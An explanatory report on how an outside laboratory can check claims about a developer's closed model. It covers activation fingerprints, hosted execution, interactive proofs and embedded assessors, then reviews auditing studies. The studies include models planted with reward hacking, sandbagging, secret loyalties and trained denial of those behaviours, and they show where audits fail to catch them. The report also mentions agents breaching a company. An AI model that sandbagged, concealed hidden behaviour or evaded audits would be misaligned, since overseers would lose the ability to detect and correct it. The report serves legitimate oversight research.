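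Activation fingerprints tolerate small differences between runs. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps only the largest entries of the final-layer state. For example, a two-entry fingerprint of the state (0.1, −5.2, 0.3, 4.1, 0.2) is −5.2 in position 2 and 4.1 in position 4. If a checker reruns the text and gets −5.19 and 4.12 in the same positions, that is close enough to match. Another model would probably have its largest entries elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-8B, a fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262,000 bytes for the full states. In their experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

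*DiFR* uses random projections of activations instead. Given a reference copy of the model, its method distinguished a 4-bit quantised version from the normal one almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999) after two output tokens. A related method that compares only the tokens, given the random seed, needed about 300.

A matching fingerprint is good evidence that someone ran the reference model on that text. It doesn't show that customers get the same model, and a fingerprint of the final layer doesn't authenticate a separate file of activations from layer 16. To authenticate that file, A would have to fingerprint layer 16 when it made the recording, and a checker would have to rerun the model and compare the result with the file. B can't do this check because it doesn't have the weights.

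In principle, B could do without a checker if A used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets A commit to a set of weights and then prove that a result came from them without revealing them. *zkLLM* (2024) reports producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is slow if B wants hundreds of transcripts from a much larger model. B would also still have to check that the public service uses the committed weights, for instance with a two-sample test.

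### Four arrangements that keep the weights with the developer

If B can't check A's data alone, A can give up some control over how it produces them. The main options differ in who runs the computation, which also determines whether B can change an activation and observe the effect.

| Arrangement | Who runs the computation | Can B intervene on activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted execution | B's code, on A's machines | Yes, if A allows the code to write as well as read |
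| Published tests with signed results | A, following public instructions | Only by proxy, if the instructions specify the edits |
| Interactive proof | A does most of the work and B rechecks a small sample | Not by itself; B would need hosted execution for the rechecks |
| Embedded assessor | An outside specialist inside the company | By proxy, if the assessor's agreement and tools allow it |

### Running B's code on A's machines

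Researchers already do this with open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library, NNsight, and a shared computing service, NDIF. The researchers built them because large models are expensive to run, not to keep the weights secret. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of processor memory just to load.

The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code. NNsight records the code as a graph of operations to run later, with "getters" that read values from the model's computation and "setters" that write values back. NDIF receives the graph, runs it inside the model's forward pass, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. A setter can't affect the values that its own getters read, because the computation would then be circular.

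In their example, a few lines of code set three neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also compute gradients, update weights and run training loops. B could use such a service to repeat A's measurement on new texts, edit the activations along A's probe direction, and run the random control edits, all without A's help.

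A would need a more restrictive version, because NNsight exposes the inputs and outputs of every part of the model. If a part is linear with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent pairs of inputs and outputs determine it completely. A closed-model host would have to block direct reads of the weights and limit how many numbers it releases. B needs much less than that for most tests. A probe score at each token and the final answer might be enough, and A could return those without releasing any full activations.

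Hosted execution doesn't prove that A has loaded the right model, so B can send the same prompts to the host and to the public service and run a two-sample test on the outputs. If the outputs match and edits to the activations have sensible effects, A would have to maintain a second working model that behaves like the real one to commit fraud. That seems like more trouble than most false claims would be worth.

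### Publishing signed results

A company that won't run outsiders' code can still run tests they have written, as Peng and Nair propose for closed models of electricity grids. Each of their 13 tests changes how a file describes a grid without changing the grid itself, for instance by renumbering its junctions. The model's predictions should stay the same once the renumbering is undone. Each of the 17 configurations they examined failed at least six tests.

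Peng and Nair suggest that developers who keep their weights private could run the public tests internally and publish signed or hashed records of the results. The records would show which tests applied, how large the discrepancies were and how bad the worst cases got. A benchmark should also record failed and unsupported tests instead of dropping them. The proposal is only a few sentences long, and Peng and Nair haven't tried it on a closed model.

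A public test for A's model might replace the names in a puzzle and record whether the settling point moves. B could also specify an intervention in the instructions, with the layer, the edit and the random controls.

A signature identifies who issued a record and shows that nobody has altered it since. A hash that A published earlier shows that A hasn't replaced the record. Neither shows that A ran the test honestly, or that A didn't run it ten times and sign the best result. B can make this kind of selection harder if A first publishes a hash of the weights and code, B then chooses the test texts at random, and A has to publish one result for every text.

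In their own audit, Peng and Nair found an indexing bug in one of the open models by reading its code and swapping intermediate values. An outsider could have learned from a signed record that the model failed, but couldn't have used the record to find the cause.

### Interactive proofs

With signed results, B either trusts A's figures or repeats all of the work. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study a middle option in which the model's owner does most of the evaluation and an auditor who doesn't trust the owner checks it with little work.

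Suppose A, the model's owner, claims that forced answers match final answers in 90% of transcripts. B, the auditor, is willing to accept the claim if the true rate is within 2 percentage points of 90%, and wants to reject it if the true rate is off by 7 points or more. The gap g between these tolerances is 0.05. The number of evaluations grows as 1/g for B and 1/g² for A, so, ignoring constants, B needs 1/0.05 = 20 and A needs 1/0.05² = 400. Without A's help, B would need about 400. For a gap of 0.01, B needs 100 evaluations with A's help, and A needs 10,000.

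A simple spot check achieves these rates. B chooses 400 transcripts at random, and A reports whether the answers matched in each one. B confirms that about 90% of A's verdicts are matches, then rechecks 20 of the 400 at random. If the true match rate among the 400 is 83%, A has to lie about at least 28 transcripts to report 90%. The chance that all 20 checks miss the lies is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. With 60 checks it is about 1%, so the constant factors matter in practice.

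Couteau and colleagues improve on this mainly by reducing how much data A has to send. They also prove that no protocol can reduce the number of evaluations further, apart from constants. The number of texts B needs depends on where they come from. If B collects real conversations, it needs about 400, although it evaluates only 20. If a program generates the texts from a random seed, B needs to generate only about 20. The two sides can take the seed from something neither controls, such as a lottery draw.

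Disagreement about grading shrinks the gap quickly. If the two laboratories' verdicts differ by κ on average, the effective gap is g − 2κ. When they give opposite verdicts on 1% of transcripts, κ is 0.01 and the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.03. A then needs about 1,100 evaluations instead of 400, and B needs about 56 instead of 20. At 2.5% disagreement, the gap is zero and the protocol no longer works. Replies that change from run to run could cause similar trouble for B, although the paper treats each side's verdicts as fixed.

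The proof assumes that the model doesn't change during the process, so it doesn't protect against drift or substitution. B also has to be able to evaluate the 20 transcripts itself. B can use the public service if the claim is about outputs, but needs some way to run those 20 cases on A's machines if the claim is about layer 16 or the effects of editing it.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works within a company, usually on its premises and with its equipment, and reports publicly. Until recently, outside testers mostly worked through an API. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test.

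The case for giving external evaluators more access grew after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

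On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". It says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so outsiders will see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.

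Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

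These terms give B much of what it needs. If Anthropic's risk assessors can record and edit activations, METR presumably can too. The exclusion of architecture might still be an obstacle, since a finding about a layer "two-thirds of the way through" reveals something about the number of layers.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The newsletter thezvi reproduces more of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

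| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
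| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw written reasoning, selected evaluations and past transcripts, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Use of its own platform to analyse model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

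Critics compared these terms with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the scopes are narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, whom the company had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing.

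The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI often also approves the members of the assessment teams. It contrasts the terms with METR's view in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. The blog thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

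OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

Some of these objections matter less for B than for someone auditing the company's conduct, because an assessor doesn't need Slack to rerun a recording. Control over models and checkpoints matters more, because an assessor who can't choose the checkpoint may authenticate the wrong one. Of the four projects, only Goodfire's centres on model internals. Analysing internals implies reading activations, though not necessarily editing them. But Goodfire works closely with OpenAI, which makes it less suitable as a neutral witness.

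B could ask an assessor to run a small check. A would publish a hash of the weights it used. The assessor would confirm that the hash matched the stored model, compare that model's outputs with those of the public service, and choose 20 of A's 400 transcripts at random. For each, it would record layer 16 again, compare the recording with A's file, and run B's edits alongside the random controls. The report would need only a few numbers per transcript and no description of the architecture, so even a cautious company might agree to it. Under its current terms, Transluce could publish such a result for a released model but not for an internal one. B would still rely on an assessor that the company had agreed to admit.

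## How well auditors do at each level of access

Even with genuine data and careful rules, Laboratory B could draw the wrong conclusion about Laboratory A's model and never find out. To learn how often auditors are right, researchers test them on models whose hidden flaws or habits they already know. Typically, the researchers plant a flaw or habit in a model, give auditors a certain kind of access, and compare the auditors' conclusions with what was planted.

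### Varying access, queries and probe size together

Arguments about audits usually concern how much of the model an auditor may see, but an auditor who sees little could also send more queries or analyse the replies with a more powerful method. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far this makes up for limited access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors and output a verdict. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the output probabilities and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

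They used three tasks:

- estimating a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups (if it says "yes" to 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15);
- detecting when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input;
- detecting lies by a language model.

The score for the first task is the average error of the estimate. The other two tasks use AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

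| Task | Score from outputs alone | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Already accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| False responses | 0.50 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, except for the smallest probes |
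| Lies | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer and by at most 0.01 with each further layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

Access to a model's hidden layers barely helps an auditor estimate the fairness gap, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor who only counted predictions would have a standard error of up to 0.5 with four queries and up to 0.1 with 100, if the queries were split evenly between the two groups.

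To test whether auditors can detect false responses, Goyal and colleagues had the developer borrow its response from the nearest input that gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. Probes given only a "yes" or "no" scored 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had, because either answer could belong to any input. On average, the score rose by 0.08 with the logit, 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle layer, and 0.05 with the first. The first layer probably keeps information about the input that later layers have lost.

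B would face a similar problem if A attached the wrong transcripts to its recorded activations, by mistake or on purpose. B could ask for activations from an early layer as well as the layer in A's claim, and check whether a probe can identify each token from its activation. The exact gains won't carry over to language models, because these classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers. The developer in this experiment also borrowed real activations, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect invented ones.

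### Detecting lies in language models

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

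Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers had an average AUROC of 0.90. Those with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better, at 0.92, despite having one-thirtieth as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the average was 0.98. For Mistral, however, enough transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

This comparison may overstate what B would gain from a hidden layer. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of its tokens, which discards their order. A lie in this test is a wrong answer to a factual question, so an auditor who could look up the facts might detect most lies from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better with the same resources.

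The hidden layer that helped was also 97% of the way through the model, and the next level of access down provided only eight numbers summarising the log-probabilities. If a service returns full logits, B can recover the final hidden state up to a change of coordinates, and might get much of the same benefit without asking A for activations.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model gave a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing.

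As the number of transcripts rose beyond about 560, the probes' scores on new kinds of lie often fell, while their scores on the original kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. In Llama, the drop was smallest for lies told in a game whose system prompts can also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation.

### Auditing games

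In an auditing game, one team hides something in a language model and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Three of the four auditing teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed.

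This result suggests that greater access helps, but it comes from a single game. If one of the four teams had failed for a reason unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. The later audit with natural language autoencoders succeeded without training data but still required the weights.

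In a UK AI Security Institute game that also tested for false alarms, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*) gave auditors five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on capability tests. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception, but they could not train the models. They classified one model in five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended for deployment was a sandbagger.

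The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models on a few correct answers. They corrected two of their verdicts but changed a right one to a wrong one, so their score rose from one to two out of five. Coin tosses would get at most one of the five right about 19% of the time, so neither score is clearly different from guessing.

Training was still the most useful technique. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have caught the second sandbagger if they had trained it on the right task.

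The deception probes correctly identified one sandbagger but also gave false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Other researchers have cited this game as evidence that black-box access is not enough. But these auditors had the weights throughout, so the game also shows that internal access helps little when auditors can't tell which readings to believe. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models aren't enough to estimate detection rates. The sandbaggers may also have been unusually hard to detect, because the other team had trained them to fool evaluators.

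### Replacing human auditors with an agent

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to admit it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses per audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten to report.

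With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text that has no chat formatting (58.0%);
- writing the user's side of a conversation (53.2%);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the tool has supplied (51.6%).

Without the second model's prompts, the agent did no better with these techniques than with chat. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

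Whether tools that read or alter activations helped auditors depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

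These figures depend on both what the activations contain and how well one agent used the tools. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features found several related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

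B might not be able to use the three best tools. They count as black-box because they don't require the weights, but they do require the auditor to control the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, or to write the start of the model's reply. If a commercial service allows neither, B can only chat with the model in the ordinary way.

Some behaviours are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that simple black-box tests never detected a model's secret loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured, and rarely detected it when they did.

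### An audit through queries alone

Queries were enough to find nearly every flaw in a blinded audit of medical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death, or death or dependency, after a stroke. Each model used 25 facts about the patient. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each:

- one underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by 1 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a risk of 50% into 27%;
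- one reversed the effect of a known risk factor;
- one added a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment began.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit any inputs and received only the predicted log-odds. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest reversal.

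Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, so an auditor who didn't know whether a model was flawed would have to check every item on the list. When a model did have a planted flaw and the audit succeeded, the flaw was easy to find in the list, because it came first in 68 of 69 cases.

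Access to the weights helped Astra only a little. Astra also wrote a formula to approximate each model's predictions, and for the two unflawed neural networks, the formula explained 95.1% of the variation in predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it could only send queries.

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24, again through queries alone. The comparison with Astra is uneven because they wrote the program knowing what they had planted. But Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well black-box auditors find a flaw that nobody has described to them.

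B has a similar advantage, since B knows from A's claim what to look for. But B's task is harder in other ways. An auditor of a model with 25 inputs can vary them one at a time and read an exact score after each change, whereas a language model accepts a practically unlimited range of texts, and B may see only words in return.

### What missing training data costs

Training data matters even for claims about a model's outputs, because it may include published test questions. Casper and colleagues mention this problem, called contamination, as one reason auditors should be able to see datasets.

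Suppose A reports that forced answers matched final answers on 90% of a published set of questions. If the training data included 60% of those questions with their answers, the model might recall each answer immediately and match every time. The rate on the other 40% would then be 75%, because 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%. B would also get 90% on the same questions. B needs questions that nobody published before the model's training ended, and it may have to rely on A for that date.

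Contamination can also affect an AI auditor. Liu and Yang concede that Astra may have already been exposed to the results of the stroke trial behind their models, because the trial is public.

B also can't interpret what a model says about itself. In *AuditBench*, half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents about tests of a fictional AI system. When a prompt identified a model as that system, the model behaved as the documents described. At first, many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. After further training on conversations with the admissions edited out, they rarely did, although the behaviour remained. An outsider without the training records could not have known that the researchers had trained the models to deny their behaviour.

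The same problem affects introspection tests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made a model far more likely to report an injected concept by adding a document about introspection to the prompt. Models trained since 2025 may have had Anthropic's introspection paper in their training data, and B can't tell how much that affects their answers.

B also usually can't tell where a behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with training data can trace a problem to a particular dataset or a decision by the developer. Outputs are a poor substitute because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each of their 14 behaviours both through example conversations and through documents. If B found that one of these models flattered its users, B could not tell from the flattery alone which method they had used.

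### Recovering the topic of fine-tuning

B could recover some information about training if A supplied activations from before and after it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it over all the samples:

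δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

δ reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text was unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues inserted δ into the model during a word-repetition task, the model predicted words related to the training data. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, and the answers resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes began describing a baking method when asked for a joke.

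One AI agent received results from the activation differences between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model, and could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad topic of training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover. On a five-point scale of accuracy and completeness, the agent with activation differences scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

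Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces result from overfitting to a narrow subject. If every training example is about baking, the model's predictions improve when its activations lean towards baking in every text. In a test on three models, replacing the activations along δ with those of the original model worsened predictions of the training data in all three and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

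The traces shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original data, none of their agents averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left minimal traces or none. We can therefore infer little from the 91% about the training of a commercial assistant, and B could not expect δ to show whether a reward for short reasoning made A's model settle early. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that similarly narrow training may have made the *AuditBench* models easier to audit than real ones.

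The file would be small, because the method needs only five averaged vectors for one layer. But A would have to keep the earlier version of its model and run both versions. B would need a model to put δ into to use the more informative ways of reading it. One weaker method requires only the model's final normalisation and output matrix.

### Laboratories testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. Both used the other's API, with some outer safeguards relaxed, so this was essentially black-box testing by experts.

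An exchange like this can show whether a pattern of behaviour appears when a different laboratory chooses the inputs. It can't be scored like an auditing game, because nobody planted a behaviour for the testers to find. If the testers find nothing, the behaviour may be absent or they may have missed it. Each company could investigate an odd result by looking inside its own models, but not inside the other's. Embedded assessors may be able to look inside the models they test, depending on their terms of access.

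### The dispute over sufficient access

Casper and colleagues' main objection to black-box audits is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, show that it never happens. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs for those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. If a service combines a model with filters, the auditor can't study them separately.

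With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, look for failures by altering activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning revealed abilities that the auditors' prompts had not.

Casper and colleagues' argument that activations can show the *absence* of a problem is weaker. They imagine an auditor checking whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. They argue that if a classifier could not tell the user's politics from the activations, this would be stronger evidence against such behaviour than a collection of harmless replies. But the classifier might fail because it is too limited, like the linear probe that could not reliably read the answer from the toy system Late.

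Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can partly replace one another, so an auditor who is refused access could ask for more queries instead. Their results support this for only some tasks. In estimating the fairness gap, queries made access unnecessary rather than replacing it. In detecting false responses, no number of queries could replace access. Lie detection was the only task in which more queries made up for less access, and for most of the models they did so only partly.

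Their experiments also gave auditors activations at most. Auditors had no weights, gradients or training data and could not intervene on the model, so the experiments did not test most of the techniques that Casper and colleagues recommend. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access partly because the results reflect how a system would behave in practice, but it does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

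A single scale of access also leaves out how long auditors have and what they may investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

B should therefore ask A for the specific access needed to test the claim, rather than a general level of access. To test a claim about forced answers, B needs to run many queries on new questions, with enough control over the prompt to cut the reasoning short. To test a claim about a probe, B would learn more from one relevant layer's activations on several new kinds of question than from every layer's activations on the original kind.
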